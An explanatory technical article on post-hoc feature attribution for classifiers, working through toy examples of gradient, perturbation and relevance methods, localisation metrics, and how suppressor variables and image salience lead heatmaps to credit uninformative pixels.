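# Post-hoc feature attribution: why it localises imprecisely, what it costs, and how it fails with few samples and many input dimensions

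## How a trained classifier is asked where its evidence lies

Feature attribution techniques score each part of an input by its importance to a machine-learning model's prediction. The parts may be the pixels or patches of an image, the words of a document, or the connections in a brain scan. For images, software usually draws the scores over the picture as a coloured heatmap. Most of these techniques are post-hoc, which means they analyse a classifier after it has been trained. Researchers developed them because a deep neural network has too many internal values for anyone to tell, by inspecting them, why it classified one slide as "tumour" and another as "healthy".

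A pathologist who sees a red patch on such a heatmap will tend to assume it marks the tumour. Whether that assumption is justified depends on how the scores are computed.

### Train first, interrogate afterwards

Machiraju, Derry and colleagues (2024), in *Prospector Heads*, describe the usual procedure as two steps: train a classifier on labelled examples, then interrogate its behaviour to infer which features belong to the class. (They propose a rival to this procedure, so they are not neutral about it.)

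Take a microscope slide of tissue whose only label is "tumour". The label covers the whole image, and nobody has outlined the tumour itself. A training set holds $n$ labelled images, each consisting of $d$ numbers, the input features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$. A digitised pathology slide can run to a billion pixels, while $n$ may be only a few hundred. Training adjusts the weights of a network $f$ to make this average penalty small:

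$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f(x^{(k)}),\, y^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th image, $y^{(k)}$ is its label (1 for tumour, 0 for healthy), and $\ell$ grows as the score moves away from the label. No term in the sum refers to a place in the image. If two patches always turn dark together in the training slides, a network can reach the same penalty by relying on either patch or both.

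In the second step the network stays fixed, and an attribution method computes a score $\phi_i$ for each feature $i$ from the network's outputs, gradients or internal activations. Machiraju and colleagues note that reading these scores as a location assumes that the classifier implicitly segments the image while classifying it, and that this segmentation can be extracted afterwards.

A slide small enough to work out by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Cut it into three patches, A, B and C, and describe each by one number for its tumour-like staining, from 0 (blank) to 1. Suppose training has produced the network

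$$f(x) = \min(1,\; x_A + x_B)$$

so that staining in A or B raises the score up to a ceiling of 1, and C has no effect. On this slide all three patches hold tumour, $x_A = x_B = x_C = 1$, and the network gives the maximum score of 1.

### Gradient methods

The input gradient is the simplest attribution:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly, though many implementations take its absolute value. On the toy slide, $x_A + x_B = 2$ is well above the ceiling, so a slight change in any patch leaves the score unchanged and all three gradients are 0. The heatmap is therefore blank even though the tumour score is at its maximum.

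Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raised this objection with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 lifts the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

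$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. On the toy slide, with a blank reference, patches A and B both equal $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the reference to the slide. Their sum reaches the ceiling at $\alpha = 1/2$. The gradient with respect to each of them is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so A and B each receive 1/2, and C receives 0. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and here that difference is 1.

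Attributions depend heavily on the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts the methods into one notation, illustrates this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct because they decompose different changes in the score.

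The straight-line path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later papers gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four other sets of axioms, each of which uniquely determines the method. These results give the method mathematical support, but a user still has to accept one of the sets, and none of them determines which reference to use.

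Grad-CAM works further up in the network. An image network of the convolutional kind computes grids of numbers called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ positions, then add the maps and drop the negative values:

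$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose the layer has two maps on a 2 by 2 grid. The first map has a 4 at top left, the second has a 3 at bottom right, and all other values are zero. If their averaged gradients are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted sum is 2 at top left and −0.6 at bottom right. ReLU changes the negative value to 0, so only the top-left cell is highlighted.

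Real grids are finer but still coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues report a grid of 14 by 14 cells for two standard networks. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a block 16 pixels across. Software then stretches the grid smoothly over the image. A tumour smaller than a block will not get a sharp outline, however good the classifier is.

### Perturbation methods

Instead of using gradients, one can change the image and watch the score. Occlusion covers one patch $p$ with a reference value and records the drop:

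$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image without that patch. On the toy slide, covering A leaves B, which is enough to hold the score at 1. Covering B leaves A. Both patches get 0, even though covering the two together would take the whole score away. Occlusion measures correctly how far the score falls when one patch alone disappears. For a pathologist looking for tumour the result is badly misleading.

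Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which covers many patches at once. It divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and records the score for each altered image. It then fits a linear stand-in $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is intact and 0 if it is grey, by minimising

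$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x_z$ is the altered image, the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $x_z$ departs from the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many superpixels the explanation may include. For the toy slide, we leave out $\Omega$ and halve the weight for each patch greyed out. A fit over all eight combinations gives A and B 1/3 each, C 0 and the constant $\phi_0$ 4/9. The stand-in therefore scores the original image, the one it is supposed to explain, at 10/9, while the network's actual score is 1.

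Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected to this in general terms: LIME's weights are heuristic, and its scores need not add up. They proposed SHAP, which takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Let $v(S)$ be the network's score when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features. Then

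$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The formula averages how much the score rises when feature $i$ is added, over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. In the toy slide, A adds 1 if it comes before B and 0 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so A gets 1/2. B also gets 1/2, and C gets 0. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that use a linear stand-in like LIME's, only these values satisfy three conditions: the values add up to the prediction, absent features get 0, and a feature whose contribution grows does not lose credit. They also showed that LIME's regression yields exactly these values under one choice of weights, and called that version Kernel SHAP.

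The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be "absent". Most networks cannot run on an image with a part missing, so SHAP averages the score over plausible values for the missing features. Practical versions usually draw those values as if the features were independent, even though neighbouring patches of tissue are not. Sarpong and Commey point out that when features are correlated, the averages with and without the independence assumption generally differ, which leads to different Shapley values.

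Methods that satisfy the axioms can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the reference at zero and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the first feature with the entire score, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Although they proposed Integrated Gradients, they called a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

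### Relevance methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the output score as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. A neuron $j$ that holds relevance $R_j$ passes it down in proportion to what each neuron below contributed to it:

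$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the output of the lower neuron and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection. If a neuron with relevance 1 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it hands back 0.75 and 0.25. The division misbehaves when contributions nearly cancel, so a common variant adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies that variant, together with other rules, to tissue images much like the slide here. Its heatmaps show pixels in favour of a class in red and pixels against it in blue.

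LRP passes relevance back through a network's connections, so we need to specify them for the toy network. One version has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_A + x_B)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_A + x_B - 1)$, and the output $h_1 - h_2$. On the slide $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, so LRP divides the output's relevance of 1 into 2 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$. It then splits each share equally between A and B, so both patches get 1/2. Another version has a single hidden neuron, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_A - x_B)$, and the output $1 - h$. On the same slide $h = 0$, so the score comes entirely from the constant, and LRP (with $\varepsilon$ in the denominator) gives A and B 0. Yet the two networks give the same score for every slide, because staining is never negative.

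Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP for this kind of defect, arguing that attributions should depend on what a network computes, regardless of its wiring. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as free of the defect under its standard rules for particular architectures. The arithmetic above supports Sundararajan and colleagues, at least for the basic rule.

Here are the scores for the toy slide side by side. Grad-CAM is missing because the toy network has no feature maps.

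| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, blank reference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, weight halved per grey patch | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley value, blank for absent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| LRP, two hidden neurons | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| LRP, one hidden neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a linear classifier $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the attribution formulas differ only in what they multiply the weight by. For a feature with weight 2, value 0.9, reference value 0 and dataset average 0.4, the input gradient is the weight itself, 2. Integrated Gradients and occlusion give $2 \times (0.9 - 0) = 1.8$. LRP multiplies the weight by the value, which also gives 1.8, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as an extension of this product to deeper networks. SHAP,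 with independent features, gives $2 \times (0.9 - 0.4) = 1$. All these scores depend on the learned weight, so if training got the weight wrong, switching methods will not correct the attribution map.

### What the model used, and where the evidence is

All the methods in the table give patch C a score of 0, which is correct in that the network ignores C. But C contains tumour, so the 0 is an error if the map is meant to show where the tumour is.

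One purpose of feature attribution is to find out what the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues accordingly define attribution as the contribution of each feature to the prediction. A map that succeeds at this is faithful, meaning that it "accurately reflects the model's logic" (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*). The other purpose is to find the class evidence in the image, such as the tumour, the binding site or the diseased patch of lung. Machiraju and colleagues define feature attribution as identifying the parts of an input most responsible for its belonging to a class. Success at this is called localisation. The two definitions agree only when the model relies on the true evidence, and on all of it.

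A classifier may rely on a part of the image that doesn't show the disease. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is trained on images from two hospitals, and the one that treats most of the pneumonia patients leaves a small metal mark in the corner of every film. The mark appears on 95% of the pneumonia images and 5% of the others. If there are equally many of each, a network that checks only for the mark is right 95% of the time. A perfectly faithful heatmap for this network highlights the corner and leaves the lungs dark. It doesn't help locate the pneumonia, but it exposes a serious flaw in the network. A heatmap that highlighted the inflamed lung would look right to a radiologist but would misrepresent what the network used.

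Ribeiro and colleagues report a similar case in text. They trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The attribution was useful here because it exposed the classifier's reliance on a word that has nothing to do with atheism.

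A poor localisation score has at least two possible causes: the classifier relied on something other than the object, or the attribution method misrepresented a good classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the method or artefacts of the altered images. In their example, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, Integrated Gradients also highlights pixels of the leaf. Scoring against a box around the butterfly would count those pixels as mistakes, even though an object's surroundings can be real evidence of what it is.

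### Scoring a map against a known region

When someone has outlined the true region, several metrics can measure how well a heatmap matches it. Suppose a slide has 100 patches and the tumour fills 4 of them. A heatmap ranks all 100 by importance, and the tumour patches come 1st, 2nd, 5th and 10th.

The pointing game uses only the top-scoring point. A map scores a hit if that point falls inside the region, and accuracy over many images is the fraction of maps that score a hit. This map scores a hit, and would still do so if the other three tumour patches came last.

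The user must choose a cut-off to calculate precision. If they keep the six highest patches, three of them are tumour, so precision is 3/6 = 0.5. Recall, the share of the tumour that is marked, is 3/4. Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), combines the two by dividing the area shared by the marked patches and the true region by the total area they cover. Here that is 3/(6 + 4 − 3), about 0.43. A perfect match scores 1. The hospital-mark heatmap would score 0 on overlap and precision and miss in the pointing game.

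A different cut-off would change precision, recall and overlap. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing a cut-off by summarising precision across all of them, as recall rises from 0 to 1. One standard estimate averages the precision at each rank where a tumour patch appears, which here gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5 + 4/10)/4 = 0.75. A random ranking would score around 0.04, the tumour's share of the slide. This low baseline makes AUPRC suitable for small targets. Accuracy is useless for them because a map that marks nothing is correct for 96 out of 100 patches.

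Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM localises objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared it with human-drawn boxes. For the network's top prediction, the localisation error was 56.5% and the classification error 30.4%, so out of every 100 photographs the network labelled about 70 correctly and Grad-CAM boxed the object correctly in about 43. This is a respectable result for a network trained only on labels, and better than the 61.1% error of plain-gradient maps, but someone deciding where to take a biopsy would want greater accuracy.

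### Three charges, and who still uses the methods

Machiraju and colleagues criticise the two-step procedure for three reasons. The regions it marks are often inaccurate and irrelevant to the class. It can require so much computation, especially on large inputs, that it may be no more practical than having an expert annotate the image. It also needs ample labelled data, because the classifier must be trained before its predictions can be explained.

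Their support for these claims is uneven. They cite five earlier works for the charge of inaccuracy, but the charge conflates the two purposes. Their appendix cites a single theoretical paper both for SHAP's trouble in finding class-specific regions and for its failure to reveal model behaviour. The charge of heavy computation can hold only for some methods, since an input gradient takes one backward pass while an exact Shapley value needs the score for every subset of features, which is over a million subsets at $d = 20$. They give no citation for the claim that the procedure needs a lot of data. That claim is plausible when a network must learn from scratch, with $d$ in the millions and $n$ in the hundreds. But the same paper reports that foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) can learn a class from a few labelled examples, and a user could build a classifier on one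 of those and explain that. How much data the procedure needs is therefore an empirical question, as are the other two charges.

Despite these problems, the methods are still in use. Madsen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that industry relies mainly on post-hoc explanations, including for insurance and loan decisions, because few firms have the expertise to build models that are interpretable by design. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) calls Shapley values "a convincing candidate" for attributing a model's prediction to its input features. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still describe feature attribution as one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose keeping the methods and having every study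 report its assumptions, such as the reference input and what "absent" meant, on a ten-item checklist.

Madsen and colleagues think post-hoc maps are most justified in work like drug discovery, where a highlighted stretch of a genome is only a hypothesis that a laboratory experiment then tests. A heatmap on a patient's slide is often not checked this way.

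## Uninformative pixels marked as important in a benchmark with known answers

A heatmap can mark a region that has nothing to do with the class even when the classifier makes no mistakes and the attribution method works as designed. Two features are enough to produce the effect. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $\nu$ be measurement noise that is also 1 or −1, independent of the label. The classifier receives

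$$x_1 = y - \nu, \qquad x_2 = \nu$$

which gives four equally likely cases:

| Label $y$ | Noise $\nu$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The value of $x_1$ determines the label when it is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0, so a model given only $x_1$ is right 75% of the time. A model given only $x_2$ is right 50% of the time, which is chance. Adding the two features cancels the noise and gives the correct label every time. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the label that helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Social scientists described such variables as early as 1941.

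The perfect model, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, gives both features a weight of 1, so the input gradient scores the noise as highly as the signal. Methods that multiply the weight by the feature's value can do worse. In the first row of the table, Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero, occlusion, LRP and SHAP with independent features all give $x_1$ a score of 0 and the noise, $x_2$, a score of 1, which is the whole prediction.

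*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023; XAI means explainable AI) gives a medical example. Suppose a physiological marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex will diagnose better than one that uses the marker alone, and an attribution method will mark sex as important. A clinician could easily conclude, wrongly, that sex is a risk factor.

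### Correcting the weights with the data

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. The Haufe transformation replaces each weight by the covariance between that feature and the model's prediction:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(x_i, f(x)\bigr), \qquad \text{or for all features at once,} \quad a = \Sigma w$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example every column of the table averages zero, so the covariance is just the average product. For $x_1$ it is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1, and for $x_2$ it is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0. The matrix form gives the same answer:

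$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The −1 in the lower left corner removes the importance attributed to $x_2$. This entry reflects the noise that the two features share, which cannot be inferred from the weights.

The correction yields one map for the whole dataset, but a clinician wants a map for one patient. It also requires estimating the covariances, and the reliability of those estimates depends on the number of samples. Finally, the transformation can assign importance to features that the model ignores. If the data held a third feature identical to the label, and the model gave it a weight of 0, its covariance with the prediction would still be 1. The ignored patch C on the three-patch slide would likewise be marked as important if its staining rose and fell with that of the other two. Such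 a map can help someone looking for tumour, but it would mislead someone checking what the model used.

### Which methods credit the noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of methods do with a more general version of the example. Their first feature is the label plus bell-shaped noise of standard deviation $s_1$. The second is noise alone, with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have correlation $c$. They analysed the best classifier possible for such data, whose weights are

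$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that scales the weights to unit length. The suppressor has a non-zero weight whenever the noises are correlated. The table gives the credit that goes to it.

| Method | Credit to the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | $-\alpha c\, s_1/s_2$ |
| LIME | roughly proportional to the gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | non-zero |
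| SHAP, features treated as independent | $-\alpha c\,(s_1/s_2)\, x_2$ |
| SHAP, correlations taken into account | non-zero, and varies with $x_1$ too |
| Permutation importance (shuffle the feature, record the rise in error) | $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ |
| Pixel flipping (switch the feature off, record the rise in error) | $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ |
| Haufe transformation | 0 |
| FIRM (how much the average prediction varies with the feature) | 0 |
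| Shapley shares of the explained variance, from the full model | 0 |
| PatternAttribution (a relative of LRP that uses Haufe's covariances) | 0 |

The suppressor can receive more weight than the informative feature. For $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, the formula gives weights of about 0.44 for the informative feature (the paper prints 0.42) and 0.90 for the suppressor. Keeping only the top-ranked feature would therefore keep the suppressor, which is only noise.

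Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to these methods' use of training-data statistics, including correlations, whereas most of the other methods use only the model. Using correlations isn't sufficient, though, because the version of SHAP that accounts for them still assigns importance to the suppressor. In the first row of the small table above, it would give each feature 1/2.

The pixel-flipping row also matters for evaluating other methods, because researchers often use pixel flipping to test whether those methods' heatmaps are faithful. Such a test gives a heatmap a higher score for including suppressor variables.

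These results also rule out a shortage of training data as an explanation for the misplaced credit. The classifier here is the one that unlimited data would produce, so more data would only bring a learned model closer to it, including its weight on the suppressor.

### From two features to 64 pixels

Wilming and colleagues had earlier built the same problem into images of 8 by 8 pixels, divided into two classes. A signal that depends on the class forms one blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distractor, which varies at random from image to image, appears in the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covers the whole image. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the class, but a model can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

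They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset, and scored the resulting maps by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so a random map scores 0.5. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect, and the Haufe transformation, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution approached a perfect AUROC. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, only slightly better than random. Permutation importance and LRP rated the upper right corner, which has no signal, as much more important than the lower left corner, which has signal and no distractor.

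The two best-scoring methods were PatternNet and PatternAttribution. When Wilming and colleagues used them to draw maps for a single image, the maps closely matched each method's average map for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image itself. This doesn't lower the methods' scores in this benchmark because the signal is always in the same place, whereas the location of a tumour varies.

### XAI-TRIS: larger images and harder tasks

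Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved the problem to images of 64 by 64 pixels, and to neural networks and tasks that no linear model can solve. The evidence in each image is a tetromino, one of the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, here a T or an L. There are four tasks:

| Task | What separates the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
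| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, multiplied into the background |
| Rigid | A T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image: both bright or both dark in one class, one of each in the other |

Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; the same noise after heavy blurring; and photographs from ImageNet. The blurred noise is where suppressor variables come in. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so a pixel just outside the shape reveals the noise underneath it, and a network can subtract that noise. For additive tasks with a fixed shape, an image is

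$$x = \alpha\, H(a) + (1-\alpha)\, G(\eta)$$

where $a$ is the shape, $H$ softens its edges slightly, $\eta$ is the noise, $G$ is the blurring (absent for white noise), and $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the signal.

Each of the twelve datasets has 40,000 images, with 36,000 of them used for training. That is almost nine training images per pixel, so a shortage of data cannot explain bad maps. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model (for the linear task only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They chose the signal strength so that test accuracy would exceed 80%, and they report averages from 85.8% to 100%. They evaluated maps only for images that the models classified correctly.

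They compared sixteen attribution methods with four baselines that ignore the model. Two are edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters, which respond wherever brightness changes abruptly. The other two are random numbers and the image itself.

Importance mass accuracy, one of their metrics, is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the shape. A T made of four 8 by 8 blocks covers 256 of the 4,096 pixels before softening widens it, so a map that spread importance evenly would score about 6%. Another metric is based on the average distance the importance would have to move to cover the shape evenly. This distance is divided by the longest distance in the image (89 pixels), and the result is subtracted from 1. Importance that lies 9 pixels off target on average still scores 0.90, so a fairly poor map can score high on this metric.

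Clark and colleagues publish the scores as box plots without a table of numbers, so this section gives their order instead of exact values. No method scored best on every task. Maps were usually worse on blurred noise than on white noise, and the difference was clearest in importance mass accuracy on the rigid task. On photographs, the average maps were noisier, and those for the fully connected network tended to highlight the background.

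| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Strong on the linear task and on XOR with white noise; worse when the shape moves |
| LIME | Poor in all tasks at this image size; better on an 8 by 8 version |
| Permutation importance | By mass accuracy, strong in many tasks with the convolutional network, poor with the fully connected one |
| Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP, Shapley sampling | Nearly the same as one another in most cases |
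| Laplace edge detector | On blurred noise, ahead of nearly all methods for the rigid and XOR tasks |

For the rigid task on blurred noise, the Laplace filter performed best for the fully connected network and nearly best for the convolutional one. The filter has no access to the network, so its good performance came from information in the image alone.

The comparison slightly favours the filter. Blurring removes the edges from the background and leaves the shape as the only sharp object, so an edge detector can find it very easily. On precision, a stricter metric that counts only the highest-scoring pixels, most attribution methods beat the baselines in most combinations of task and model. So "no better than an edge detector" is fair for particular tasks but too harsh as a summary of the benchmark. Clark and colleagues advise taking the results on the rigid task "with a pinch of salt",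 because the shapes had to be unusually conspicuous for the networks to learn it.

In three of the four tasks, the drop from white to blurred noise, which they put down to suppressor variables, could be partly due to fainter shapes, because they also used a weaker signal on the blurred background. The signal strength was 0.375 on blurred noise against 0.575 on white noise for the rigid task, and 0.04 against 0.64 for the multiplicative one. Only XOR had the same strength, 0.1, on both backgrounds.

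Two networks that classified the same images well could also produce very different heatmaps. A hospital that replaced one accurate classifier with another might therefore see different heatmaps for the same diagnoses.

### Watermarks and salience

Suppressor variables may not be the main cause of misplaced credit in photographs. The evidence comes from *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 pictures of each animal. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class but could still act as a suppressor by overlapping the animal. The third had no watermarks.

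The networks trained on the first version used the clue. Their AUROC (here the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher dog score than a random cat picture) was 0.92 on test pictures with the same link between watermark and dog, and 0.79 on pictures without that link. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test picture.

If attributions reflect what a network has learned, they should give the watermark much more importance for the first group of networks than for the others. Clark and colleagues applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP, to each test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while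 whether it had been linked to the class in training explained at most 3%. The watermark stood out in the maps even for networks trained on pictures without watermarks, and the maps looked much like the output of a Laplace filter.

They conclude that the methods respond mainly to salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image. The methods also gave watermarks substantially less importance when the encoding stored bright pixels as small numbers, which supports this conclusion. Any method that multiplies by the pixel's value would be expected to do this.

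Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had them (AUROC 0.87 on the half-and-half test pictures, against 0.90 on clean ones). The watermark therefore did affect their output, and the maps may be partly faithful in marking it as important. But this doesn't explain why the maps were so similar for networks that had learned to exploit the watermark and networks that had not.

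The study also casts doubt on a well-known success of LRP. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier of horse pictures and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class. They took this as proof that the classifier relied on the watermark. It may well have, but LRP would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

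### The reply: the model does use these features

There is a good argument for marking suppressor variables themselves as important. In the two-feature example, the model adds $x_2$ to $x_1$, and without $x_2$ the best achievable accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A faithful map has to show $x_2$, and a method that gives it zero hides this dependence. For instance, a hospital would want to know that a diagnostic model uses the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes, because the model will fail wherever that entry is missing or wrong.

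Among the critics, Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model may help with debugging, and Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, say that suppressors can clearly be useful to a model. Some researchers, including Janzing and colleagues (2020), have gone further and argued for the version of SHAP that ignores correlations. That version gives $x_2$ full credit in the two-feature example.

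Under this reply, attribution still describes the model's computation, but users can't interpret it the way most of them want to. If a faithful map should include pixels that carry no information about the class, a pathologist can't infer from a red patch that the tissue under it is abnormal.

Crediting suppressors also makes attribution less useful for debugging. If a map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the network could be relying on a hospital's metal mark, like the classifier described earlier, or using the corner to correct for exposure. Relying on the mark will cause errors at other hospitals, whereas correcting for exposure improves the diagnosis. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues more generally that methods that credit suppressors cannot distinguish them from features associated with the label, and that recognising such an association is a precondition for finding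 a shortcut.

Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only those features that an attribution method marks as important and that are also statistically associated with the label in the data. This check would remove $x_2$ but keep the hospital's metal mark, which is associated with pneumonia in the data. Someone would still have to look at the film to identify the mark.

### What should count as an important feature

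The check relies on a definition that Wilming and colleagues propose for the whole field, under which a feature may count as important only if it is statistically related to the label by itself. This works well for the linear examples but poorly for the XOR task in their colleagues' benchmark. In that task, the T is bright in half of the images of each class and dark in the other half, and so is the L. No pixel of either shape is related to the label by itself, so the definition makes every pixel in the image unimportant. A Haufe transformation of a perfect XOR classifier would also be blank, since all the covariances are zero.

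Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features that are associated with the label "by construction". But the construction can be described in more than one way. One could generate exactly the same images by tossing a coin for the brightness of the T, then making the L match or oppose it depending on the class. The T is then a suppressor variable, random noise that a model needs in order to interpret the L.

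*cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses the problem causally. In the two-feature example, the label and the noise both affect $x_1$, so $x_1$ is a collider. Knowing a collider's value makes its causes informative about each other. If $x_1$ is 0, $x_2$ determines the label, although $x_2$ alone carries no information about it. On this view, suppression and collider bias are the same phenomenon, and deciding how much importance to assign to $x_2$ requires knowing how the data were generated. For tissue slides or brain scans, that knowledge is usually incomplete.

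Other papers look for a technical remedy. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the work from linear classifiers to non-linear models. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether removing correlations between features before training improves the maps. In the two-feature example, a standard form of whitening helps only partly. It replaces the features with two uncorrelated ones, $(2x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{5}$ and $(x_1 + 3x_2)/\sqrt{5}$, and the perfect model gives the second new feature half the weight of the first. That feature is still mostly noise, but it contains some of $x_1$, so it is slightly informative and its score no longer refers to a single measurement.

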